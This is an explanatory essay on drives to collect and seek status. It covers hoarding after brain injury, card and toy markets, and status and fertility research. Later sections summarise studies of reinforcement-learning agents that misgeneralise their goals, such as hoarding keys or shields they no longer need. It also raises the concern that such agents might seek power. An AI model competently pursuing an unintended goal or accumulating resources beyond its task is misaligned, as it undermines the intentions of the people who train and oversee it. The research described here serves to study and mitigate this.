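The best evidence for a drive to collect comes from people who started hoarding after a brain injury. *A neural basis for collecting behaviour in humans* (Anderson, Damasio and Damasio, 2005) reports on 86 people with damage to limited areas of the brain, none of whom had collected abnormally before the damage. A close relative of each person answered a standard questionnaire about the person's collecting. Thirteen had begun to accumulate huge numbers of useless objects, and they continued despite the obvious harm and other people's efforts to stop them.

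Some hoarders filled their homes with junk mail, spoiled food and broken appliances, according to Scientific American. Medical Economics' *collecting gone amuck* describes a woman who ordered large quantities of clothes she didn't need from catalogues, most of which her husband intercepted and sent back. Nobody gains respect by keeping spoiled food, so status can't explain this behaviour. Confusion can't explain it either, because the hoarders did as well as the other patients on tests of memory and of the ability to plan and control their actions.

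All 13 patients had damage to the mesial frontal region, the part of the frontal lobes where the two halves of the brain face each other. Most of the deeper structures that drive hoarding in animals such as rodents were intact. Creighton Archives' *A Neural Basis for Collecting, Hoarding, and Related Disorders* lists several brain areas, most of them deep, where damage makes other animals hoard less. Anderson, Damasio and Damasio concluded that these deeper structures predispose people to acquire and keep things, and that the mesial frontal region normally restrains this urge and adjusts it to circumstances. On this account, everyone has the urge, and the injury removes the restraint on it.

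Thirteen patients are too few to establish this. Even if all 13 had damage in the same region, the true share of such hoarders with that damage could be as low as about 75%. The researchers also relied on relatives' accounts of the patients' behavior, and some relatives may not have noticed milder collecting before the injury.

The more basic difficulty is that brain damage can create a new problem as well as reveal an existing urge. A person who can no longer judge what is worth keeping will fill a house with rubbish without wanting any of it very much. The woman with the catalogues was actively acquiring things, so poor judgement about what to throw away can't be the whole explanation for her. Several of the deeper structures are also involved in many kinds of motivation, so finding them intact shows only that the patients could still want things. The evidence would be stronger if people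 with damage to those structures lost interest in collecting they used to enjoy, as the animal research predicts.

*Forced collectionism after orbitofrontal damage* (2002) reports on one patient who collected only household electrical appliances after damage to the front of the brain. If the injury released an inherited urge to collect, the focus on appliances must have come from the patient's experience, because appliances are too recent for people to have evolved an urge to collect them.

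Hoarding also occurs without brain injury. The anthropologist Sasha Newell cites an estimate that hoarding disorder affects 2.5 to 5% of people, and a 2018 study that found it evenly spread across Britain, Spain, Japan and Brazil. Many researchers take such a pattern as a sign of a biological cause. Newell objects that historical and anthropological work links problem accumulation closely to capitalist economies. The 2018 study can't settle the question, because all four countries have capitalist economies and plenty of cheap goods.

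### What hoarding animals have in common with us

The argument from brain damage depends on a comparison with animals that hoard. Some, such as hamsters and bees, keep their food in one place they can defend. Others, including many tits and chickadees, hide each item separately so a thief can't take everything. Black-capped chickadees hoard more as the days get shorter, according to research cited in *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food*. Day length is a good cue because the days shorten before winter makes food scarce.

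The cues that trigger hoarding can also be imprecise. Scientific American reports that rats and crows hoard mostly food but occasionally take useless objects such as beads. When a rat stores beads, its drive to acquire things has attached to the wrong target, much like the mayfly on the road.

People may not have inherited a drive to hoard food like that of bees, birds and rodents. Those animals are such distant relatives of one another that food hoarding almost certainly evolved several times, and none is closely related to us. *The Individual Division of Food Hoarding in Autumn Brandt’s Voles (Lasiopodomys brandtii)* describes how other species survive shortages by migrating, living off body fat, hibernating or stealing from those that store food. Mobile foragers cope by moving and sharing, so a strong urge to store food would have helped mainly settled groups.

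### What collectors say they want

Most collectors have no brain injury or disorder. Research cited by Creighton Archives found that the majority of young children and at least a third of adults collect something. Some researchers see ordinary collecting and hoarding as two ends of a continuum, according to Scientific American's *Love of Garbage*. *Forced collectionism after orbitofrontal damage* distinguishes the two more sharply, describing normal collecting as a planned search for particular things. The distinction matters because someone with a general urge to have more would be less selective than a stamp collector, who passes up nearly all the world's stamps.

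Pokémon cards come from a Japanese game and cartoon series of the 1990s. Collectors told The Star that rarity and nostalgia help drive the cards' prices (*A bull market for Pokémon cards, fuelled by Pikachu and nostalgia*, 2026). Nostalgia is a personal attachment that an owner can enjoy without anyone else knowing, but owners gain from rarity mainly when other people know about it, because a card can be rare without being any nicer to look at.

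A single purchase can also combine several motives, such as the thrill of a gamble, the approval of friends and profit. Nintendo Life's *By Definition, Pokémon TCG Is No Longer A Hobby* describes its writer opening a packet and finding a Charizard worth $600 while friends cheered. The writer had spent a little over $600 trying to get one, and within a few months the card was worth nearly $900.

### How a collection becomes a score

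In the card market, scarcity can turn an object into something like a chess rating. Companies such as PSA grade the condition of cards on a scale that goes up to 10. *Why Pokémon Cards Are Booming and How They Get Their Price* (Sunny K S, 2026) reports that two copies of one Pikachu card sold for $785 and $2,200 on the same day in November 2026, and lists grading and scarcity among the things that set prices. UltraBall, a company that tracks card prices, counted 525 Pokémon card sales of $100,000 or more between January and mid-October 2026, 406 of them for cards with PSA's top grade (*A $16.5M Pikachu Illustrator Leads 525 Six-Figure Pokémon Card Sales*, 2026).

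Seven of the ten most expensive cards were never sold in packets, and the most expensive, at $16.49 million, was originally a prize in a magazine's drawing contest. Only a few dozen people can own such a card, which makes it a good sign of rank, and also a good investment if other collectors keep wanting it. A different card sold for $38,400 in 2024, and a copy in the same grade sold for $2.7 million in September 2026.

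Sets work differently, because they give a collector a finishing line. Manufacturers can make the line hard to reach by selling items in packaging that hides which one is inside. Suppose a series has 14 designs, all equally likely, at 79 yuan each. The first box always holds something new. When a collector still lacks k designs, the chance that the next box holds one of them is k/14, so it takes 14/k boxes on average to find one. The expected number for the whole set is

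14 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/14) ≈ 45.5

which would cost about 3,600 yuan. Finding the last two designs takes 21 of those 45 or so boxes. In practice collectors swap duplicates, buy the missing items from one another or pay for a complete set, so few would spend that much.

Collectors want the design they are missing more than a duplicate, which suggests they are chasing a goal, as the chess players chased a personal best, and not just more toys. Manufacturers can also change what counts as a complete set. A Pokémon set released in January 2025 is numbered out of 131, but its most valuable card is number 161. Bleeding Cool's *Pokémon TCG Value Watch* (2026) tracks that set's prices every month for people who want to finish it. It is written by one of them, a self-described completionist who watches the market to know when to buy, so the resale price matters even to someone who may never sell.

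### Labubu when the shortage ended

We can't tell from prices how many buyers are attached to an object and how many hope to resell it, because both groups push prices up. We can learn more from a sudden increase in supply. If a toy becomes easy to buy, people who like it still want it, while resellers lose their profit. People who wanted it because few others had one also lose interest, like the rich woman whose handbag everyone could copy.

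Labubu is a toothy, rabbit-eared plush toy that the Chinese company Pop Mart often sells in sealed boxes. Labubu and related characters made up about 40% of the company's revenue in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Pop Mart suffers $33 billion rout as Labubu craze unravels* (2026). To drive out resellers, Pop Mart made about ten times as many Labubus. Many models then lost more than half their resale value, and some sold for less than the shop price, according to Inside Retail's *Can Pop Mart sustain growth as the Labubu craze fades?* (2026). One hidden design that cost 99 yuan in shops resold for more than 4,000 yuan in June 2025 but only 752 yuan that September, according to Gulf News' *Mini Labubu prices sink 24% from peak as speculative mania cools*.

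If nearly all the buyers had been resellers, sales should have collapsed soon afterwards. Instead, Inside Retail's *Can Pop Mart survive Labubu fading?* (2026) reports that revenue from Labubu and its related characters was only 7.5% lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. This suggests that many people wanted the toy itself. However, Labubu was hard to find in 2025, so sales then probably understated demand. Far more toys were available in 2026, so interest could have fallen much more than revenue did.

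Pop Mart did much worse in the next quarter, July to September 2026, when its total revenue was 45 to 50% lower than a year earlier and its revenue in the Americas was 70 to 75% lower. Still, Inside Retail calculates that the company's sales were about 70 to 90% higher than in the same months of 2024, before the craze peaked. Some of the lost buyers were presumably speculators, but sales would have fallen in the same way if people had been buying for fashion or status.

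Customers also moved on to other characters. Sales of Twinkle Twinkle rose nearly sevenfold in the first half of 2026, and sales through Pop Mart's online sealed-box draw rose by 83%. People may have wanted novelty or the gamble of opening a box more than Labubu itself, although visits to the online draw had dropped off by the autumn. In the third quarter, sales in Pop Mart's own Chinese shops and vending machines fell by only 5 to 10%, while its online sales in China fell by 45 to 50%. Someone who goes to a shop for a toy with little resale value probably wants the toy, but may want just one. Revenue doesn't show how many each person bought, since a million people with one Labubu each bring in as much as 50,000 people with twenty, and only the second group would suggest a drive to accumulate.

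## Do the new targets still serve the purpose the drive evolved for?

A new target can serve a drive's original purpose, as a chimney does when a swift nests in it instead of a hollow tree, or fail to, as a road does when a mayfly lays its eggs there. Careers and platinum cards still serve the purpose of the status drive if people who gain status today have more children than people who don't. The drive has a purpose only in this evolutionary sense, so a childless person who enjoys being respected isn't making a mistake.

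### More sex but no more children

Before industrialisation, rich men usually left more children. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* describes about 15,000 wills that English men made between the sixteenth and twentieth centuries. The wealthiest men left nearly twice as many offspring as the poorest. In much of the world, richer people later came to have fewer children than poorer people. *The reproductive ecology of industrial societies* (2016) notes that some researchers took this as evidence that people are badly adapted to industrial societies.

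Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, found no relationship between status and number of children in a representative sample of French-Canadian men. He then used how often the men had sex to estimate their potential fertility, roughly how many children they would have fathered without contraception. Status accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in this estimate. He concluded that high-status men would still have had substantially more children without contraception and monogamy.

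Monogamy matters because a woman can have only about one pregnancy a year. Suppose a couple has a 3% chance of conceiving each time they have sex. A man who has sex 100 times in a year with one partner has a 95% chance of conceiving a child. If he instead has sex 20 times with each of five partners, the chance is 46% with each, so he fathers 2.3 children on average.

The 62% is probably too high. It implies a correlation of about 0.79, far above the 0.19 that von Rueden and Jaeggi found between status and reproductive success in nonindustrial societies. "As much as" also suggests that it was the highest of several estimates. Pérusse presumably relied on men's own accounts of their sex lives, and high-status men may exaggerate more. But even a much weaker link would support the conclusion that status still brought men sex and no longer brought them children.

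### Income and children in national records

More recent whole-population records show a different pattern. Kolk (2022), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, added up the yearly incomes of Swedes born between 1940 and 1970 and compared the totals with how many children they had. Men with higher incomes had more children in every generation. Women born in 1940 had slightly fewer children if their incomes were higher, but for women born in 1970 the pattern was close to the men's. Much of the link between higher income and more children comes from the low incomes of people with no children.

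Part of the change among women reflects how Kolk measured income. His main measure includes child allowances and parental-leave pay, which people receive because they have children. According to his summary, *Income and fertility*, the results for men were similar when he counted only income from work, but the relationship for women became positive only among those born in the 1970s. Lifetime totals also can't show whether the income or the children came first, because having children can change what people earn.

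van Wijk (2024), in *Higher incomes are increasingly associated with higher fertility*, largely avoided this problem by measuring income two years before each birth. He used records for everyone of childbearing age in the Netherlands and compared people of the same age, education, employment status, migration background and number of existing children. The table shows how many times as likely the highest-earning fifth were to have a child in a given year as the lowest-earning fifth.

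| Group | 2008 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Men, any birth | 1.64 | 1.89 |
| Women, any birth | 1.41 | 1.61 |
| Men, first child | 2.38 | 3.11 |
| Women, first child | 1.63 | 2.44 |

The gap widened because births fell most among people with low incomes. Income made little difference to whether people had a third child. Van Wijk couldn't tell whether low earners were going without children or only having them later.

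The link between status and having children varies more for women than for men across countries and generations. *Lifehistory Trade-Offs Influence Women's Reproductive Strategies* cites research by Nettle and Pollet which found that, among people born in Britain in 1958, childlessness rose with income for women and fell with income for men. *Salaries, degrees, and babies* reports that Japanese women born between 1956 and 1970 were less likely to have children if they had a university degree, while male graduates were more likely to have them in almost every generation. The evidence that status helped our ancestors reproduce is mostly about men, so it is hard to say whether these women have lost an advantage that earlier women had.

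Status could still help people reproduce where birth rates are low, because natural selection depends on how many children people have compared with others. At 2022 rates, Dutch women would have an average of 1.49 children, too few to keep the population from shrinking. But if high earners had 1.7 children on average and low earners had 1.2, any inherited traits that lead to high earnings would still become more common.

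Income is only a rough stand-in for status, and none of these studies measured how much people wanted status. They also didn't cover newer targets such as follower counts and game ratings, which may bring neither money nor partners.

### When the pursuit gets in the way

Having status and pursuing it can have opposite effects on how many children a person has. A woman who spends fifteen years becoming a surgeon may have fewer children than she otherwise would have, even if surgeons have more children than other people. Yong, Lim and Li (2023), in *When social status gets in the way of reproduction in modern settings*, argue that modern life makes people spend so much effort on status that they delay having children or never have them.

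Their argument starts from ancestral groups of up to about 150 people with small differences in rank. A moderate amount of status was enough there, so someone could earn it and still have time for a family. Yong and colleagues say that three things have changed:

- Inequality is much greater, so people worry more about their position and may never feel they have caught up.
- Cities and social media let people compare themselves with far more people, many of them richer or more successful.
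- Life is safer but more crowded, which may encourage people to build up skills and resources before having children.

The third point comes from life history theory, which concerns how organisms divide limited time and energy between development and reproduction. The authors acknowledge that its use in human psychology is controversial.

Their main example is East Asia, where some countries had birth rates as low as 1.10 children per woman, compared with 1.68 in Western Europe and 1.84 in the United States. They argue that East Asian societies rely heavily on formal signs of status, such as degrees and job titles. Once most people have finished high school, someone who wants to stand out needs a university degree, and once degrees are common they need something more, with each step taking more years.

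The evidence is mostly indirect. In one study, people in Singapore rated the jobs available to them as less prestigious than people in Sydney and Melbourne rated theirs, and this difference was associated with less desire to marry and have children. But Singapore and Australia differ in many other ways, and the study asked what people wanted, not how many children they had. In an experiment, people who imagined shopping for luxury goods became more materialistic, which was associated with wanting fewer children. This result needs an independent replication, because Shanks and colleagues used a similar method to test whether romantic cues affect spending and failed to reproduce the effects reported earlier.

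Research also links crowding to having children later and having fewer of them, but Yong and colleagues say nobody has confirmed that a sense of competition explains the link. *Income and Sex Moderate the Association Between Population Density and Reproduction*, a later analysis of 23 nations, found that crowding reduced fertility less among people with higher incomes, especially men. That fits the idea that people in crowded places compete for resources, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that crowded places are expensive and richer people can afford the space for children.

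Yong and colleagues doubt that economic explanations are enough, partly because poor people often have more children. But that is no longer true in Sweden and the Netherlands, so the cost of children looks like a better explanation there. Van Wijk suggests that people now want a higher income before starting a family because housing and childcare cost more and parents wish to invest more in each child. Some of the cost of raising a child can itself come from competing for status, though. Parents who pay for private tutoring, for example, may be trying to secure their child's future rank.

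Status still helps the people who get it, as Yong and colleagues point out. In Japan, men with high incomes and full-time, standard jobs are the most likely to be married. A man who gives up competing may do worse than one who keeps competing. But if every man spends five more years competing, their ranks stay much the same and they all start families later.

Having children later doesn't always mean having fewer. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* covers 32 birth-year cohorts of Norwegian men. Men who scored high on cognitive tests had children later than low-scoring men but ended up with more. Women have fewer years to make up for a delay, so any reduction in the number of children from pursuing status is likely to be larger for them.

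### Did people inherit status as a goal?

People still want status, even if it no longer reliably brings them children. In the online essay *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Eli Tyre argues that evolution failed to make reproductive fitness people's goal, as their use of condoms shows, but did surprisingly well at making them seek status. People in very different cultures learn what counts as high status around them, whether money, technical skill, scientific citations or military success, and some spend decades pursuing it in careers that no ancestor could have imagined. Tyre was contributing to a debate about whether AI developers can give their systems the goals they intend, but the claim about people can be judged separately.

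Tyre offers two reasons why people may have come to want status and not fitness itself. Wanting status may have done more for our ancestors' reproduction than wanting descendants would have, or a desire for status may have been easier for genes to build. Byrnes gives a reason to favor the second. The brain can tell during life whether other people seem to like us, but a person's inclusive fitness becomes clear only after death, too late to serve as a reward.

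Tyre later called the essay badly written, said the criticism was appropriate, and narrowed the claim. In the restatement, Tyre accepts that evolution didn't make people pursue fitness, and that the case of status doesn't show that giving an AI system the right goals is easy. Tyre argues only against one explanation of evolution's failure, which Tyre had believed around 2020. It holds that genes can only make people like things close to the senses, such as the taste of sugar, and that these likings lead people astray when conditions change. Status doesn't fit this explanation, since people seek prestige on internet forums where they never see one another's faces. So Tyre thinks genes can sometimes lead people to pursue an abstract goal for years, using all their intelligence to work out what it requires.

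### Where was the target?

Readers objected that people put great effort into levelling up video-game characters, or into following Taylor Swift or LeBron James, with almost no benefit to their standing in the world. A reviewer of the essay replied that the drive is for human standing of any kind, including kinds that outsiders don't take seriously. A player whose guild admires her has that standing, even if her colleagues have never heard of the game.

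The reply works for the guild, but less well for someone who plays alone or for a basketball fan, who gets no respect from LeBron James. Fandom may come from a different disposition, the learner's deference to skilled people that Henrich and Gil-White described. A fan defers to a skilled stranger but never gets to learn from him. That would also be retargeting, but of the tendency to give prestige rather than the desire to have it.

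Another objection is that "status" is vague enough to make almost any behaviour look like a success. If a man spends the evening with friends, we can say he is improving his place in the group, and if he stays at work, we can say he wants a promotion. Inclusive fitness has a precise definition, so it is easy to see when people fail to pursue it. One reader replied that the concept of status is still informative, because most possible actions would leave a person's status unchanged or lower it, and people tend to choose from the few that raise it.

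Tyre raised a deeper version of this worry in a footnote to the original essay. Perhaps we call something "status" because people ended up seeking it, so they could hardly fail to seek it. The reviewer thought this was the best objection. If human genes had led us to want slightly different things, we would have called those things status. Some primates show rank through grooming, but the reviewer didn't start seeking grooming after learning this.

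A further criticism is that Tyre's essay runs together four things:

- Motivation that depends on a person's understanding of the world, and not only on direct sensory rewards.
- Deliberate planning over months or years.
- A single purpose that unites what a person does in different situations.
- A goal that matches something we can define without looking at what people happen to pursue.

The critic said that Tyre's examples show only the first two, which are common. The claim that evolution failed to give people fitness as a goal is mainly about the last two. A woman may plan her career for twenty years and also want her neighbours to admire her garden, without either desire serving a single larger aim. Most people seem to have a loose collection of status-related wishes, and the critic had never seen anyone define status precisely enough to check whether those wishes aim at it.

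Choosing a definition first solves part of this problem. Anderson and colleagues defined status in terms of other people's respect. By that definition, customers who paid for the look of a platinum card were probably seeking status, but a woman trying to beat her own crossword time at home was not, unless we count imagined admirers. The claim that people pursue status then becomes testable, but it covers less than Tyre's first essay suggested and still doesn't show that people have one unified goal.

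### Scoring the inherited goals

In *Indirect lessons from human alignment* (2026), the blogger dynomight tried a different way to judge evolution by a fixed set of goals. The post considers only goals that plausibly helped our ancestors reproduce, taken from a 2010 paper by Kenrick and colleagues. This avoids saying that evolution succeeded in making people watch short videos on their phones just because many people do. Dynomight scored how strongly people still pursue each goal, from 0 if modern people ignore it to 10 if they pursue it as strongly as our ancestors did.

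| Inherited goal | Score | Dynomight's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Food, water, warmth | 9.5 | People still avoid starving, but many eat badly |
| Safety from violence and accidents | 9 | People could do more about risks such as traffic |
| Friends and family | 6 | Television and other substitutes compete |
| Status and esteem | 10 | People seem to have lost no interest |
| Finding a mate | 8 | Substitutes and other activities compete |
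| Keeping a mate | 8 | Very uncertain |
| Parenting | 7 | Birth rates are falling, but many people go to great lengths to have children |

The average is 8.2. Dynomight says the scores are made up and other people's would differ, but it seems robust to Dynomight that inherited goals have carried over fairly well. Averaging also treats the goals as interchangeable. If each goal were needed for the next, it would make more sense to multiply the scores as fractions, which gives only 23%. Status could even lower another score, if Yong and colleagues are right that people pursue it at the expense of parenting.

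Natural selection favoured status and friendship only for their effect on reproduction. Dynomight accepts this, but argues that a goal that carried over well is still evidence that a process like selection can produce lasting goals. A goal that faded is less informative, because it may not have mattered much to reproduction.

Dynomight draws two opposite conclusions from the scores. One is that evolution failed when it gave people these separate goals as substitutes for fitness. Today, a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would ignore friends and status and donate sperm. One Dutch donor may have 1,000 children, but few men want to do the same. The other conclusion is that evolution did rather well, because people still have children despite having contraception, and some go through difficult fertility treatment to do so. Dynomight adds that culture is partly responsible, since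 many parents raise their children to want families.

### Three separate questions

Much of this dispute comes from treating three questions as one: whether the drive persists, whether it keeps its own target, and whether reaching that target still serves reproduction.

There is little doubt that the drive persists, although it is harder to say whether people want respect more than their ancestors did.

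Whether a drive still reaches its target depends on what the target was. A mayfly drawn to a road has reached its target if that was polarised light, but not if it was water. For status, the target might be other people's respect or only the belief that one has it. Someone with 10,000 fake followers has missed the first target, but may have reached the second if she doesn't know they are fake. Byrnes, whose Approval Reward responds to feeling liked, says people might become addicted to flattering digital friends, which could satisfy the drive without anyone respecting the user.

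The third question can have a different answer from the other two. Among the French-Canadian men Pérusse studied, status still brought more sex but no longer brought more children. Swedish men with high incomes tend to have more children, and the same has become true of Swedish women. To answer the question for follower counts and chess ratings, we would need data linking them to births.

The Nordic registers could also help settle whether pursuing status leads people to have fewer children. Researchers could ask people in their early twenties how much they care about being respected, then use the registers to see how much they earn and how many children they have by 45. If those who care most have fewer children than others with the same income, pursuing status would be the most likely cause, even in a country where richer people have larger families.

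## Do trained game-playing agents keep gathering things they no longer need?

Researchers can choose a reward for an agent that plays a simple computer game, train it on one set of levels, and then change one feature of the levels and watch what it does. They can't rerun human evolution with different rewards to see which drives result, but this experiment is similar.

Game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error process that Byrnes uses as a model of the brain. Each agent is a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, that chooses moves based on a picture of the game. When a move leads to reward, the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make similar moves more likely. After millions of moves, the researchers stop the adjustments and test the agent. A person's interest in upvotes can fade once the praise behind them stops, but an agent being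 tested has stopped learning, so it can't lose a habit that no longer brings reward.

### A skilled agent with the wrong goal

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a learner trained in and those it meets later. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes between changes in the starting position, in how the world responds to actions, in the reward, and in what the agent can observe. The main experiment below changes only the starting position, because the test levels contain the same objects in different numbers.

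When an agent's environment differs from the one it trained in, the agent may lose its skill and get stuck in a corner. Or it may keep its skill but use it to pursue a goal other than the intended one, which is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one, an agent learned to run and jump past obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

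Saying that an agent has a "goal" describes a pattern in its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues ask whether an agent's path fits better with seeking some reward or with reacting to its surroundings by fixed rules, as a device would. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires that the behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, but explicitly not that the agent represents the goal internally or desires it. The agent must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting, since otherwise it has simply lost its skill.

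In the agent trained to collect a coin, one part of the network predicted future reward and another chose the moves, roughly like the reward and effort halves of a drive. The first part predicted high reward at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and the highest when the agent was next to the end wall. But when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept running right all 114 times it got there. So the two parts had learned different things, and neither had learned to seek the coin.

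### Keys and Chests

In 2019 Matthew Barnett suggested a game in which an agent might learn to collect more of something than it could use. Langosco and colleagues built a version called Keys and Chests. The agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it touches. If it reaches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for picking up keys.

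The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use at most half of them. Occasionally it tried to collect the keys it already had, which the screen showed as icons in the top right corner. It would then spend the rest of the game trying to reach the icons instead of opening the remaining chests.

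The researchers describe the agent's learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this goal was easier to learn than opening chests because collecting keys gives more frequent signs of progress.

The agent kept collecting more keys than it needed, so keys had become something like a goal in themselves. The extra keys are therefore not evidence of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful, such as resources. An agent that only wanted to open chests would also collect keys, but it would stop once it had enough. Both ideas can still apply to one system. Langosco and colleagues warn that a system competently pursuing the wrong goal may seek power as a means to it, but they cite earlier theoretical work for this, and their own experiments don't test it.

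### Why collecting every key cost almost nothing in training

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and key-rich levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. Each chest needs its own key, so the agent can open at most three chests in either kind of level. All three keys are useful in an ordinary level, but seven of the ten are unnecessary in a key-rich level.

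Training gives slightly less weight to later rewards, so a chest opened at step s is worth 0.999^(s − 1). The game ends after 128 steps. Suppose it takes 10 steps to get from one object to the next. An agent that alternates between fetching a key and opening a chest will open chests at steps 20, 40 and 60. An agent that collects every key first will open them at steps 40, 50 and 60 in an ordinary level. In a key-rich level, it collects its last key at step 100, opens chests at steps 110 and 120, and runs out of time before it reaches the third.

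| | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |
|---|---|---|
| Most chests the agent can open | 3 | 3 |
| Keys with no chest to open | 0 | 7 |
| Total reward, one key and then one chest | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| Total reward, every key first | 2.86 | 1.78 |

Collecting every key first reduces the reward by about 1% in the ordinary levels and 38% in the key-rich ones. An agent trained only on ordinary levels therefore gains very little from learning the better rule. In some ordinary levels, picking up a second key on the way to a chest may even increase the reward. The reward was correct throughout, since the agent scored only by opening chests, but in the training levels an agent that pursued keys could score almost as well as one that pursued chests.

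### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in a game where an agent collects apples while monsters chase it. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points themselves. If a monster hits an agent that has a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear.

One agent was trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, and was then tested on 200-step games. By step 25 it had often destroyed all the monsters, which left it in an unfamiliar situation. It kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and it picked up more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step games. It had partly learned the intended rule, though, because it neglected apples less than an agent that always preferred shields would have.

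Training on 100-step games stopped the agent from gathering shields it no longer needed, because these games lasted long enough for it to experience play without monsters. It behaved almost exactly like the agent trained on 200-step games. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

Another of their agents kept learning throughout its life, as people do. It earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While it was still clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward, but once it became skilled it cut down nearly every tree. Its reward then stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once all were gone, the agent cut them all down and could not recover. Continued learning can therefore correct over-collecting,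 but only if the damage is reversible.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

These experiments date from 2022 and used small networks in simple games. One remedy is to include some of the unfamiliar levels in training. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that in Keys and Chests, ordinary training kept producing agents that collected too many keys until about 10% of the levels were key-rich.

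Their theory explains why training with a small share of key-rich levels can fail. Suppose the best score in every level is at most 1, and a share α of the training levels is key-rich. An agent that plays perfectly in ordinary levels and scores nothing in key-rich ones loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best average score can therefore produce this agent whenever α is no larger than ε. If 1% of levels are key-rich, for example, an agent within 0.01 of the best average could still fail every key-rich level.

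Minimax-regret training concentrates on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible play. The shortfall is called regret:

regret = best possible reward in the level − reward the agent gets

In the illustration above, an agent that collects every key first has a regret of 0.03 in an ordinary level and 1.10 in a key-rich one. If a second program keeps choosing the levels with the highest regret, the agent will get many more key-rich levels until it learns to handle them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent within ε of the best possible result on this measure also scores within ε of the best on any mixture of levels the second program could have chosen.

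This method requires knowing how well the agent could have done, which the researchers could calculate exactly in these small mazes. With three keys and ten chests, there are 6 orders in which to take the keys, 720 ways to choose and order three chests, and 5 ways to interleave the two, which makes 21,600 routes to check. Using this calculation, their strongest method avoided the problem in Keys and Chests at every non-zero share of key-rich levels they tried, down to one in 100,000. That method also made altered copies of levels where the agent did badly, so a few key-rich levels could quickly become many.

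In a more complicated setting nobody can check every route to find the best possible reward, so the researchers also tried estimating regret from the best reward the agent has ever achieved on that level. With this estimate, the strongest method did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. Chests are scarce in key-rich levels, so the agent rarely opens many of them by luck. If it has never opened more than one of the three, its best and current scores are both about 1. The estimated regret is then zero, although the true regret is nearly 2, and the program moves on to other levels.

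When none of the training levels were rich in keys, the strongest method had no such levels to copy. It could still create them if the researchers let it change the numbers of keys and chests freely, but the researchers then had to know that the balance between keys and chests might matter. They also assume that the reward is correct in rare levels, which may be hard for designers to guarantee in a messier environment.

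### A familiar object in a new proportion

The agents kept gathering keys and shields, familiar objects that had become too plentiful or had lost their use. This resembles people's liking for sugar when sweets are everywhere, or the people who earned more chocolate than they could eat. It is evolutionary mismatch without retargeting, since the test levels contained no new kinds of object. A man who pays extra for a purple credit card, by contrast, wants something that didn't exist when the status drive formed. To show the same retargeting, an agent would have to start gathering an object it had never met before.

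Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. In 102 trials where it could reach the gem without crossing the red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The gem was new, and the agent apparently chose it for its colour. But the agent could only choose between two objects, each like its old target in one respect, and it couldn't accumulate either of them.

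Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring, then gave each agent pairs drawn from 24 objects. Half of the objects had a colour or shape that had never been part of any agent's goal. The researchers gave each object a score, similar to a chess rating, and used the scores to predict choices that they had not used to calculate them. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object in a pair about 90% of the time. The agents' choices therefore followed a stable order of preference, although their training had never required one.

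Most of the agents trained in two stages, with a different goal object in each. A preference for features of the first object lasted through the second stage, even when the second object didn't share them. These preferences may have lasted because, in the learning rule used earlier for upvotes, a value changes only when the event occurs. An agent that never encounters a red cross during the second stage can't learn that red crosses no longer bring reward. The preference has no effect until a red cross appears again in the test.

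Shape usually mattered more than colour to these agents, the opposite of what the yellow gem result suggested. So it is hard to predict which feature of an old target will draw an agent to a new one without testing that agent. The choices also don't show whether an agent would keep gathering objects, because each game ended when the agent reached one.

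## Do language-model agents chase money, resources or standing in new settings?

The agents that hoarded keys were small networks trained on a single game. The AI systems that companies now sell are mostly language models. These are neural networks trained to predict the next words in enormous amounts of text, nearly all of it written by people, and then trained further to follow instructions. Developers call a language model an agent when it is connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and can take a series of steps towards a goal.

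To show a drive of its own for money, resources or standing, an agent would have to meet three conditions at once:

- It gathers more than its task requires.
- Nobody has told it to gather.
- The setting differs from those it trained in.

If any of these is missing, the behavior has a more ordinary explanation. An agent that gathers only what it needs is doing its task. An agent instructed to gather in its prompt (its written instructions) is obeying. In a familiar setting, an agent may be repeating something that earned reward in training.

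The third condition is the hardest to check. Langosco and colleagues built their own training levels, so they knew exactly what was new in the test. Companies rarely publish what their language models trained on, and the training text covers so much that few settings are entirely new. An agent that joins a discussion forum was presumably trained on millions of forum posts. The studies below therefore mostly test the first two conditions.

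### Karma on a forum for agents

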